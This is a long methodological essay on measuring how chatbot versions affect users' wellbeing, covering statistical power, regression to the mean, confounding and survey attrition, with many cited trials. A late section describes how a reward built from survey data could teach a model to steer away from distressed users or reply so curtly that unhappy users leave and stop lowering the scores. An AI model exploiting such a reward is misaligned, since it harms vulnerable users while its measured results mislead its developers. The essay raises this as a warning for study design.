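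Sometimes a developer can identify affected users in only one arm, for example when a new version offers to check in next week and the old one has no such feature. *Variance Reduction for Experiments with One-Sided Triggering using CUPED* (Deng, Yuan and Salama-Manteau, 2021) gives an unbiased estimator for this case that recovers some of the lost precision. The developer can also run both models on the same inputs and look for cases where their outputs differ, as in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024). But two language models will word almost every reply differently, so the developer would need a stricter criterion, such as whether the advice itself changed.

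### Significant results from small experiments

With 1,000 users per arm and no baseline survey, a developer has a 20% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 SD. A measured difference has to exceed 0.088 SD to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction will overstate the true difference by at least three quarters. On average, these results would be about 0.11 SD, more than twice the true difference.

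*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that the relative exaggeration in significant results always grows as power falls. When power is below 50%, the confidence intervals around those results also contain the true value less often than they should. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin of a study with 6% power. Its significant results were 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% of them pointed in the wrong direction. A developer with 1,000 users per arm and a true difference of 0.01 SD would be in almost exactly this position.

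Zhao and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 SD on loneliness, with the same standard error as in the example above. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, significant results from such a trial would average 0.11 SD. They had registered loneliness as a main outcome in advance, so they didn't pick it because it came out well, but anyone planning a replication should probably allow for a smaller effect.

A partial remedy is to shrink estimates towards zero, as *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes. Suppose past experiments suggest that true differences between versions have a standard deviation of about 0.05. With a standard error of 0.045, the developer should multiply the estimate by 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.045²), or about 0.55. This turns a result of 0.11 into 0.06, close to the true difference of 0.05. The correction's accuracy depends on the assumed spread of true differences,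 which few developers will have enough past wellbeing experiments to estimate well.

### Experiments with giving up social media

One social media experiment offers a useful comparison because it was large enough to measure effects of this size. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election. A randomly chosen 27% stayed off for six weeks and the rest for one week. At the end, 17,802 people in the Facebook experiment and 13,480 in the Instagram experiment reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

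Leaving Facebook improved emotional state by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram by 0.041 SD. The average effect on a single question was equivalent to 3.8% of people moving up one step, such as from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Even with nearly 18,000 people, the Facebook experiment could reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.04 SD, judging by the width of its confidence interval.

Smaller experiments had suggested larger benefits. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people abstained for at least a week. Their weighted average effect was 0.11 SD, and the largest estimate, 0.47 SD, came from a trial with 140 people. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, reports an effect of 0.28 SD on depression, compared with 0.039 SD for Facebook and 0.026 SD for Instagram in the large experiment. Exaggeration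 may not explain the whole gap, because the trials differed in their participants and in what they asked people to do. Expectations may also contribute, because everyone in the large experiment gave up the platform for at least a week, which made the two groups' expectations more alike.

Leaving a platform for five extra weeks seems like a bigger change than switching to another version of the same chatbot. If leaving changes emotional state by only 0.04 to 0.06 SD, many differences between versions probably have smaller effects, and the bottom rows of the sample-size table apply. The comparison is inexact because people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps.

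Small effects on individuals also don't rule out large effects on a society. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that trials of social media remove one person from a platform while that person's friends stay on it, so they can't measure what happens when everyone joins or leaves. A chatbot that changes how millions of people handle quarrels could likewise affect people who never use it. Felton recommends randomising whole groups, such as schools, to capture these effects. This takes more people, because members of a group resemble each other. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.02 between members' scores, the required sample roughly doubles.

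### Several outcomes and many versions

A developer who tests five unrelated outcomes, each at the 5% level, has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm when the versions are identical. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For five outcomes, the threshold falls from 5% to 1%, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.58 and increases the required sample size by about half.

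The Instagram result had a p-value of 0.016, but the team had registered 61 outcomes, most of them political. Adjusting for all 61 raised the figure to 0.14, above their threshold of 0.05. Facebook's result stayed below the threshold after the same adjustment. Naming one main wellbeing outcome in advance avoids much of this adjustment.

Subgroup comparisons have the same problem, with fewer people in each. Leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, more than twice the estimate for any other group. But Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and the differences among the four groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.062).

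Comparing many versions also exaggerates how good the winner is. If ten identical versions each have 1,000 survey answers, the luckiest will score about 0.05 SD above its true average, which is as large as the effect the developer hopes to find. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the right response depends on the developer's purpose. The highest raw score should be a good guide for a developer who only wants to pick the best version, but one who wants to know how good the winner is needs to correct the estimate or test the winner again on new users.

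Picking a version also takes less data than proving that it is better. With 1,000 users per arm and a true difference of 0.05 SD, the better version will score higher 87% of the time, but the result will be significant only 20% of the time. If the true difference is 0.01 SD, the better version will score higher 59% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

### What a null result can rule out

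A null result rules out only differences outside its confidence interval. When Kirk and colleagues compared warm and cold models, the interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD. A difference of 0.1 SD is therefore very unlikely, but a difference of 0.03 SD in either direction is still quite possible.

Smaller trials rule out much less. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments, with just over 870 participants in total, that found no mental health benefit from asking young adults to keep their social media use below half an hour or an hour a day. Even if the researchers had pooled everyone into two equal arms, 80% power without baseline adjustment would have required a true effect of about 0.19 SD, three times the Facebook estimate. Most participants also exceeded their limits, which diluted any effect.

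To show that two versions are practically the same, a developer can use an equivalence test. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and declares the versions equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −margin and +margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure is two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. If the versions are truly identical, 80% power requires about 17.1 (1 − r²) / margin² users per arm, or 3,500 for a margin of 0.05 SD at r = 0.7. The results from Kirk and colleagues would pass at that margin but fail at 0.02.

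Choosing the margin is a value judgement. A loss of 0.02 SD is about half a point on the 100-point WHO-5 scale, which is how far the average would fall if one user in nine gave one answer a step lower. Nobody would notice this in a single user, but among 100 million users it would mean about 11 million lower answers.

### Why a very large company still runs short

A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily put 80,000 of them in each arm, but getting that many to answer two surveys, weeks apart, is much harder. Meta placed invitations to the Facebook experiment at the top of 10.6 million people's news feeds. Of these people, 673,388 clicked, 19,857 entered the main sample and 17,802 finished, or about one in 600 of those invited. At that rate, detecting a difference of 0.01 SD with baseline adjustment would take about 95 million invitations, and a difference of 0.05 SD would take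 about 4 million.

A chatbot company should be able to recruit a larger share of its users, because it wouldn't have to ask anyone to give up an account. But only 6% of people clicked on Meta's invitation. Paying people helps up to a point. Participants received at least $25 for completing the two surveys, and at that rate, collecting enough responses to detect a difference of 0.01 SD would cost about $4 million per comparison.

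The company will also want to make many comparisons. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Typical experiments last between three days and three months, and teams often can't make them larger because of competition for users. Most rely on clicks and visits, which are far more plentiful than survey answers because the platform records them automatically for everyone.

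A study can get more from the same users by randomising several features independently. Kirk and colleagues did this with warmth, topic and memory, so all three comparisons used the full sample. The method requires features that a developer can switch on and off separately, such as a memory setting or an instruction about tone. Two separately trained models differ in many ways at once, so they need their own comparison.

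## Changes in mood that the chatbot did not cause

People choose when to open a chatbot, and they often do so because something has gone wrong. Even if the chatbot has no effect, comparing these users with their earlier selves tends to make it look helpful, while comparing them with other users tends to make it look harmful. This bias affects studies in which a company surveys users twice, lets everyone use the chatbot as they like, and looks for patterns using its existing records of who used the model, when and for how long. Such studies cost little and could cover millions of people, whereas experiments large enough to detect an effect of 0.05 SD are expensive.

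### People who start at a low point

A very bad score on a questionnaire usually reflects both a person's normal state and something temporary, such as a bad fortnight or a careless answer. By the next survey the temporary part has often gone. Regression to the mean is the resulting tendency of people selected at an extreme score to score closer to average later, with no treatment. If the population's mean and SD stay the same and the two scores have a correlation of r, then:

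E[later score] = mean + r × (first score − mean)

Suppose the mean PHQ-9 score is 5 and the correlation r between earlier and later scores is 0.6. Someone who seeks help at a score of 16 is 11 points above the mean, and on average 60% of that distance will remain. Their expected later score is 5 + 0.6 × 11, or 11.6, even without help. This fall of 4.4 points is close to the five-point change that counts as clinically relevant.

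The expected fall grows with the outcome window, because scores further apart in time correlate less. With the correlation of 0.84 found over two days, the same person's expected score would be 14.2. A developer might therefore see scores improve a little after two days and much more after two months, and wrongly conclude that the chatbot worked slowly.

Regression to the mean would be expected to produce about two of the eight points Ruth gained on the WHO-5. Her first score was 60, so with the German mean of 67.6 and a correlation of 0.7 between first and second scores, her expected second score was 62.3.

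The formula describes the average person with a given first score, and chatbot users may not be average. Somebody who has been depressed for years usually scores well above 5 and will drift back towards their usual score rather than 5. Somebody who scores 16 in the week a relationship ends may be back to 4 two months later. If people in this second group open the chatbot mainly in their worst week, their scores will fall by more than the formula predicts.

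### Waiting lists and studies without a control group

The waiting list in a randomised trial shows how much people improve without the product. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025) compared Therabot, a chatbot designed to treat mental health problems, with a waiting list. The researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and screened them for depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Participants qualified by having symptoms at the time, and selecting people this way produces regression to the mean.

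After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, the total falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points. Without the waiting list for comparison, researchers would have attributed the full 6.13-point fall at week four to Therabot, although its advantage over waiting was 3.50 points. Between weeks four and eight, the Therabot group improved by another 1.8 points, but the waiting-list group improved by 1.6, so Therabot's advantage hardly grew.

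The improvement on the waiting list probably combines regression to the mean, episodes of depression that ended on their own, and help that people found elsewhere. The trial can't separate these causes, but that doesn't matter for estimating the chatbot's effect, because they should affect both groups. However, people who expect treatment soon may put off looking for other help and so improve less than they would have without the product, which would make the chatbot look better than it is.

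People on waiting lists don't always improve. In *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, the waiting list's average PHQ-9 score was 9.29 at the start and 9.64 two months later. Perhaps these participants joined because of their tinnitus, which can last for years, and not because their mood was at a low point. A developer therefore can't subtract a standard figure for untreated improvement from the change in a group of users.

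Regression to the mean can also affect a comparison between randomised groups that start at different levels, as in the tinnitus trial. Scores fell by 3.09 points among users of the Tinnibot app, but this group had started 2.7 points above the waiting-list group. With r = 0.6, the higher start alone would produce an extra fall of about 1.1 points. Adjusting for baseline scores corrects for this.

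Without a control group, researchers have to guess how much of a change would have happened anyway. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for four weeks. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10. Sleep, satisfaction with relationships and the number of days people left home also improved, with effect sizes (d) between 0.14 and 0.26. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes Ash, but the paper acknowledges that regression to the mean or natural recovery could explain the gains.

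The paper gives an international average of 6.7 for life satisfaction, and the users' first and later scores have a correlation of about 0.53. These figures allow a rough estimate of how users would have scored after four weeks without the app. If Ash's users came from a population with an average of 6.7, the formula predicts 5.8, which is higher than the 5.46 they reached. If the right average for these users is 6.0, it predicts 5.45. Regression to the mean could therefore easily account for the whole gain, but neither calculation shows that Ash has no effect, because nobody knows these users' normal level of satisfaction.

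People in the sample who used Ash on more days had slightly better scores at week four, adjusted for their first score. The number of messages they sent did not significantly predict any measure of daily functioning. Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that regular use may matter more than the amount of conversation. But users chose how often to return, and someone whose life is settling down might well keep a more regular routine and feel better regardless of the app.

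Sharp (2026) reports a before-and-after study with a much shorter window. JEM is a chatbot with scripted conversations about body image and eating disorders, and users in Australia and Canada could rate their mood and body image immediately before and after one of its exercises. The changes ranged from very small to large. The short window rules out most outside events, but distress can still pass by itself in that time, and people who volunteer for both surveys may be those who like the exercise. Even if the exercise did cause the changes, the ratings can't show whether they lasted until the next day.

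Loneliness studies have the same problem. In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, new users of a chatbot called Luda Lee became less lonely within two weeks, but the study did not randomise people. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes an experiment in which 300 first-term students either messaged a supportive chatbot, messaged another student or wrote one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, so the fall in the chatbot group is not evidence that the chatbot helped. Among students who messaged each other, loneliness fell by about 9%.

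### Heavy users compared with light users

A developer might try to avoid these problems by ignoring first scores and asking whether heavy users end up better off than light users. Here the main danger is confounding, in which something else affects both chatbot use and later wellbeing. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Half of all users are in low mood, and 60% of them use it heavily, compared with 20% of everyone else. Low mood now means a score 10 points lower at the end of the outcome window. Among 1,000 users, the numbers are:

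| | Heavy users | Light users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In low mood | 300 | 200 |
| Not in low mood | 100 | 400 |
| Share in low mood | 75% | 33% |

The shares differ by about 42 percentage points, so heavy users score about 4.2 points (0.18 SD) lower on the WHO-5 on average. That is more than three times the difference a developer should expect between two versions of an assistant. Surveying more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

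In this simple case, comparing heavy and light users who started in the same mood removes the difference, provided that the developer measured mood accurately. If the survey puts one person in ten into the wrong mood group, heavy users will still score about 1.7 points (0.07 SD) lower than light users in the same measured group. That error rate would be respectable for a short questionnaire, but it leaves a false effect larger than the real one the developer is looking for.

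Mood is only one of many possible confounders. The platform experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues expected confounding even in ordinary business data, partly because people with more free time use a service more both now and later.

### When mood is both a cause and an effect

When a study covers several weeks, adjusting for mood can itself cause errors. A user's mood in week four may affect both how much she uses the chatbot in week five and her later wellbeing, but it may also result from how much she used the chatbot in weeks one to three. Mood is then called a time-varying confounder.

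Suppose half of users use the chatbot heavily in the first month, for reasons unrelated to mood, and that heavy use raises the share in low mood at the end of the month from 40% to 60%. In the second month, 60% of people in low mood use the chatbot heavily, compared with 20% of everyone else, but use in that month has no effect. Low mood at the end of the first month lowers a person's wellbeing score at the end of the second by 10 points. Heavy use in the first month therefore lowers the final score by an average of 2 points, because it increases the share of people in low mood by 20 percentage points.

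If the developer doesn't adjust for mood at the end of month one, heavy use in the second month will appear to lower final scores by 4.2 points, as in the earlier example. Adjusting removes that false effect, but it also removes the real effect of heavy use in the first month. Among people with the same mood at the end of month one, heavy and light first-month users have the same final scores, because all the harm from first-month use came through its effect on mood.

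Adjusting for mood could even make a harmful chatbot look good. Suppose some light users are in a low mood because of a bereavement, while some heavy users are in a low mood only because of the chatbot. The adjustment compares these two groups because their moods are the same. The bereaved users may take longer to recover, which would make heavy use look beneficial.

Inverse-probability weighting deals with this by changing how much each person counts. The analyst estimates how likely each person was to use the chatbot as much as they did, given their mood and earlier use, and weights them by one divided by that probability. In the second month of the example, the weights are:

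| | Probability of this level of use | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low mood, heavy use | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| Low mood, light use | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Not low mood, heavy use | 0.2 | 5 |
| Not low mood, light use | 0.8 | 1.25 |

Of every 100 people in low mood, the 60 heavy users now count as 100 people, and so do the 40 light users. People who are not in low mood are weighted in the same way. In the weighted data, mood no longer predicts second-month use, as if a coin toss had decided who used the chatbot heavily. This removes the false effect of 4.2 points, while the real effect of 2 points remains because the analyst did not restrict the comparison to people with the same mood.

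A marginal structural model is an equation for the average result of each possible history of use, which the analyst can fit to the weighted data:

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = b₀ + b₁a₁ + b₂a₂

Here Y(a₁, a₂) is the final score a person would get after use a₁ in the first month and a₂ in the second, where 1 means heavy use and 0 means light use. In the example, b₁ is −2 and b₂ is 0. Epidemiologists developed these methods for problems such as estimating the effect of HIV drugs. Doctors gave the drugs to sicker patients, and the drugs then changed how sick those patients were.

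The result is reliable only if its assumptions hold. The most demanding is that the analyst has measured everything that affects both use and later wellbeing, at every point where use could change. A chatbot company would need regular mood surveys and some record of job losses, illnesses and breakups. Chat logs contain some of this information, but only for users who mention it, and heavy users have more chances to do so.

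Every kind of user must also have some chance of each level of use. If everyone in a crisis uses the chatbot heavily, there are no light users in a crisis to compare them with, and weighting can't solve that. The analyst must estimate the probabilities of each level of use correctly. "Heavy use" must also mean roughly the same thing for everyone, which is doubtful when one person spends an hour getting help with spreadsheets and another spends an hour talking about a divorce.

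Long histories make the weights unstable, because the probabilities for successive periods multiply. If users in the example made a fresh choice every week, someone who was never in low mood but used the chatbot heavily for eight weeks would have a weight of 5⁸, or about 390,000. Analysts usually reduce such weights by multiplying each week's weight by the overall share of people with that level of use. This lowers the total to 2⁸, but that person would still count as much as 256 average ones.

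### Following companion users for a year

Most of what researchers know about people who choose chatbots for company comes from data of this kind. Surveys taken at a single moment have even found associations in opposite directions. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely, and that the difference was larger among those with fewer human connections. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI had lower wellbeing. The chatbots may affect these two groups differently, or different kinds of people may turn to them.

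Repeated surveys can at least show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 people completed all four surveys, which were four months apart. At any one time, between 26% and 30% of participants had recently used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

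People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but more use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

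In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn's explanation is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so chatbot use is less likely to change it. That is plausible, but the study measured isolation with a single question, and its analyses were exploratory. The result also appeared with only one of the two measures, which makes it weaker evidence than if it had appeared with both.

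Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, including moves, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. These did not predict greater chatbot use, which is some evidence against the idea that crises explain the results. But surveys four months apart would miss many low periods that last only a couple of weeks, and Folk warned that other changes in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots.

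*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the first survey did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the second, after adjustment for earlier wellbeing and use at the second survey. It did predict heavier use a year later, which was associated with lower wellbeing. Through this indirect path, each additional standard deviation (SD) of use at the first survey corresponded to a wellbeing score only 0.03 SD lower.

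The paper's proposed explanation is that chatbots displace human company. Heavier users did spend less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But later use, time with people and later wellbeing were all measured in the second survey, so it is unknown which came first. Someone who became depressed a month before that survey might well have stayed at home, talked to the chatbot more and reported lower wellbeing.

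People who recover may also stop using the chatbot. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped, and Zhang and colleagues counted their use as zero. If some of them stopped because they had made friends, heavier use would be linked to lower wellbeing even if the chatbot did no harm. The results were similar when the researchers excluded these people, so quitting can't be the whole explanation, but people who cut back for the same reason could also contribute to the link.

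*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports a 981-person trial by OpenAI and MIT. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people used text or voice, and found that neither had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. But since the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, the trial can't show whether heavy use caused this or lonely people talked to the chatbot more.

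*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a large experiment in France that did assign chatbot use. Researchers asked half of 12,365 adults to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the rest went on as usual. The chatbot group ended up lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, and ate more meals alone. This makes it more likely that the companion studies are right about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't confirm their estimates of its size. People who are asked to confide in a chatbot may also react differently from people who want to.

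### How adjustment performed at Pandora

The best way to test statistical adjustment is to compare its results with those of an experiment on the same question. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment in which Pandora, an American internet radio service, randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to hear different numbers of advertisements per hour. The researchers then tried to estimate the effect of the ads using only the 18 million listeners in the control group, who heard different numbers of ads for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

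The table shows the estimated effect of one extra ad per hour on listening in the final month.

| Method | Hours listened | Days listened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| Adjusted for earlier listening, earlier ads, age and postcode | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Instrumental variable | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Changes within the same listeners | −6.6% | −2.4% |
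| Experiment, limited to listeners active before it began | −2.3% | −2.1% |

The instrumental variable method used only differences in ads that came from advertisers' demand for each age group in each region. The method in the fifth row compared each listener with their own earlier behaviour. It came fairly close to the matching experimental result in the last row for days listened, but overstated the effect on hours almost threefold.

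Adjusting for more variables made the results less accurate. One likely reason is that advertisers limited how often one person could hear the same ad. People who listened for many hours ran out of ads, so long listening caused a low number of ads per hour. An analyst would easily conclude instead that hearing fewer ads per hour caused people to listen longer. Goli and colleagues point out that nothing in the data would have revealed this mistake. An analyst who saw two sophisticated methods give larger effects than the simple comparison would probably have decided that the simple comparison underestimated the effects, even though its estimate for hours listened was already too large.

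In the experiment, more ads led more people to pay for the ad-free service, but the observational analysis of the control-group data wrongly suggested that more ads led fewer people to pay.

The researchers did not try marginal structural models, so their results don't show how well those models would have worked. But a chatbot company's task looks harder than Pandora's in one respect, because chatbot users decide for themselves how much to talk, often based on how they feel, whereas Pandora's system and its advertisers largely determined how many ads people heard.

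### What a model would learn from these errors

Some developers already want to train on improvements in health. Van Swearingen and colleagues list rewards focused on health improvement among the features that distinguish purpose-built mental health chatbots from general ones. If the reward came from ordinary usage data, what the chatbot learned would depend on how the developer calculated the reward.

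The person who sought help with a PHQ-9 score of 16 later scored 11.6, although the chatbot had no effect. If the reward is the improvement, the chatbot's replies receive 4.4 points. If the reward is based on the final score, they receive 6.6 points less than replies to someone at the population mean of 5. Rewarding improvement would favour whatever the chatbot tends to say to people at their worst, such as expressions of sympathy or a helpline number. Some of these replies may be good, but useless replies to the same people would receive the same reward. Rewarding the final score would discourage these replies, and the model might learn to steer conversations away from distress or to be brief with people who come back often.

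A developer can reduce the first error by rewarding only the difference between the later score and the score that the formula predicts. This doesn't fully correct for people using the chatbot during crises, because two people with the same first score can have very different prospects. In principle, the training procedure could remove both errors by comparing each reply only with other replies to users in the same state, but the developer doesn't know what state each user was in.

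Randomly assigning users to model versions removes both errors from the comparison between arms, even if the developer doesn't know what state anyone was in. It doesn't remove them from comparisons within an arm, because users still choose how often to return, what to discuss and whether to act on a suggestion. This is why people who followed suggestions improved more even when they had only chatted about hobbies.

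A company with a single version of its chatbot could still randomise by giving some new users access four weeks later than others. That delay could harm people in distress, and comparing two versions avoids it.

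## Users who stop answering the follow-up surveys

Random assignment gives each version of a chatbot a similar mix of users at the start of an experiment. Weeks later, the developer can compare only the users who answer the survey, and the chatbot may have influenced which users respond. This loss of participants, called attrition, can make one version look better than another even when both leave people equally well off.

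### Why a score is missing

The damage depends on why people don't answer. It is smallest when the reason has nothing to do with wellbeing. If a server fault blocks a random tenth of the invitations, the developer loses some precision, but the average stays accurate. Statisticians call the missing scores "missing completely at random".

Missing scores may instead depend on facts the developer has recorded. Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults*, reanalysed two American trials of depression apps with 2,201 participants. People earning under $20,000 a year made up 35% of those who answered only the first survey, but 26% of the others. If low earners who answer feel about the same, on average, as low earners who don't, the developer can correct the result by giving more weight to the low earners who answered. This case is usually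 called "missing at random", which is confusing because the gaps do follow a pattern.

The hardest case is "missing not at random", where the unseen score affects whether someone answers, even among people with the same recorded facts. Ruth might ignore the week-eight survey because she has had another row with her sister, or because life is going well and she has forgotten about the app. Her records would not show which reason applied. People who refuse consent to be surveyed can cause the same problem.

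Tests can only partly distinguish these cases. *Symptom Trajectories and Attendance in Face-to-Face and Online Psychiatric Follow-Up*, a study of 120 patients, used Little's test, which checks whether the recorded scores differ between people with different patterns of missing answers. The scores did differ (p = 0.04), so the gaps were probably not completely random. But no test on the recorded data can show whether recorded facts fully explain the gaps, because that would require the missing scores.

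### A false gain between two equally good versions

Suppose versions A and B leave users equally well off. At week eight, 80% of users in each arm would score 67.5 on the WHO-5 and 20% would score 30, so the true average is 60 in both arms. The versions differ only in who answers:

| | Share of users | Score | Answer under A | Answer under B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing well | 80% | 67.5 | 80% | 80% |
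| Doing badly | 20% | 30 | 80% | 40% |

The developer sees these averages:

A: (0.64 × 67.5 + 0.16 × 30) / 0.80 = 60.0

B: (0.64 × 67.5 + 0.08 × 30) / 0.72 = 63.3

Version B appears to be 3.3 points (0.14 SD) better, which is nearly three times the 0.05 SD difference that a developer should plan for. With 10,000 users per arm, this false gain would be about nine standard errors from zero.

In this example the response rates, 80% and 72%, give some warning, but response rates won't always do so. Suppose that 90% of the users of a version C who were doing well answered, and 40% of those doing badly. C's response rate would be 80%, the same as A's, and its observed average would be 63.75.

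A training procedure would reward such differences. Suppose one of two ways of replying to people in distress is so curt that half of the unhappy users who would have answered the survey never open the app again. Among conversations with a final score, those with the curt reply average 63.3 and those with the other reply average 60, because the users who left have no scores to lower the average. The procedure therefore makes the curt reply more likely, even if the model has no intention of driving anyone away.

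Filling in missing scores creates other errors. If the developer counts every missing score as zero, A averages 48 and B averages 45.6, and a model could raise its reward just by getting more people to answer. If the developer reuses each missing person's starting score, a version that makes people miserable enough to leave will seem to have had no effect on them.

### Who keeps answering

Paid trials keep most of their participants. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, about 95% of people came back two to three weeks after one conversation. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks, and 1,820 of their 2,028 participants reached the end of the month. Ibrahim and colleagues offered a $10 bonus, and 84% of people with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions.

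All three teams reported no significant difference in attrition between their versions, which makes large differences less likely but doesn't rule out small ones. With about 800 people on each side of the warm–cold comparison, Kirk and colleagues could have missed a gap of almost three percentage points. If the extra dropouts all came from the bottom of the scale, a gap that size would raise the average of the version that lost them by about 0.07 SD. Dropouts would rarely all score that low, but the effects in question are no larger than this.

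In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that took AI assistants away from regular users, response rates differed between groups even though participants were paid. Of 625 people, 500 answered the survey at the end of the intervention and 442 answered another two weeks later. The response rate for the first of these surveys was 86% among people who gave up AI for two weeks and 74% among the control group, who gave it up for one day. The researchers had asked the control group to abstain for a day partly to prevent unequal attrition. Money may explain the difference, because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group only $5.71.

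Response rates are much lower when people use a mental health app at home with little contact from researchers. In the data that Hamitouche and colleagues analysed, half of the participants never answered a survey after the first, and participants completed 20% of the questionnaires on average. Recruitment for those trials began in 2014 and 2016, but more recent figures are hardly better. *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026) classed 52% of users of the chatbot Ash as early dropouts. Only 298 people, or 0.3% of the users, completed the PHQ-9 both at the start and three weeks later, but this isn't a response rate because the company may not have asked everyone.

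Reminders may have raised the response rate for the final survey in *Self-Help for Depression via E-mail* from 21% to 33%. The paper describes their effect as small, but 36% of the participants who completed the survey did so only after one or two reminders.

| Study | When people answered | Share who answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Two to three weeks after one chat | About 95% |
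| Kirk and colleagues, daily chats | End of four weeks | 90% |
| Kirk and colleagues, one chat | About a month later | 87% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, chatbot arms | End of three weeks | 84% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks after the intervention | 71% |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Four weeks after the trial | 73% |
| Cachia and colleagues | Week six | 70% to 74% |
| Hamitouche and colleagues | Any time after the first survey | 50% |
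| *Self-Help for Depression via E-mail* | End of the programme | 33% |

### Whether the missing users are worse off

The evidence is mixed on whether people who drop out feel worse, so the developer can't be sure of the direction of the error. Hamitouche and colleagues found that people who never answered again had started with slightly higher depression scores (14.4 against 13.9 on the PHQ-9). Among those who did answer again, people whose depression improved by at least five points were about 22% less likely to stop answering at any given time. Some of this link may exist because people who kept answering had more time to improve. The researchers judged improvement from each person's latest score, and scores tended to fall over the 12 weeks.

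Offering someone a product can also change whether they answer follow-up surveys. In *Complaint-Directed Mini-Interventions for Depressive Complaints*, a trial of web-based self-help, 41% of the treated group missed the first follow-up, compared with 15% of the control group. Those who missed it had been more anxious at the start. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Adults with Mild to Moderate Depression* reports a similar imbalance, with final scores for 76% of the treated group and 97% of the controls. But in that trial the more depressed people in the treated group were, if anything, slightly less likely to drop out.

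Van Swearingen and colleagues, who followed users of Ash for four weeks, suggest that some people may leave because they feel terrible and others because they no longer need help. Their study included only people who answered at week four, who had used the app on a median of 19 days, compared with 11 in a random sample of other users. That sample left out anyone who hadn't opened the app in the fourth week, so the difference from all new users was probably larger.

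### Weighting the people who answer

The most common remedy is inverse-probability weighting, this time using each user's probability of answering the survey. In arm B, users who are doing well get a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and those doing badly get 1/0.4, or 2.5. The weighted average is then exactly 60, which removes the false gain.

This calculation assumes the developer knows which non-respondents are doing badly. In practice, the developer might have only a survey from before the experiment. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 users scored low on it, and 152 of them are among the 200 who are doing badly at week eight. The correlation between scoring low and doing badly later is then 0.7, which is realistic. Weighting by the earlier survey brings B's average down from 63.3 to 62.0, so three-fifths of the false gain remains. A survey in week six would probably help more, because it would be closer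 to when people decide whether to answer.

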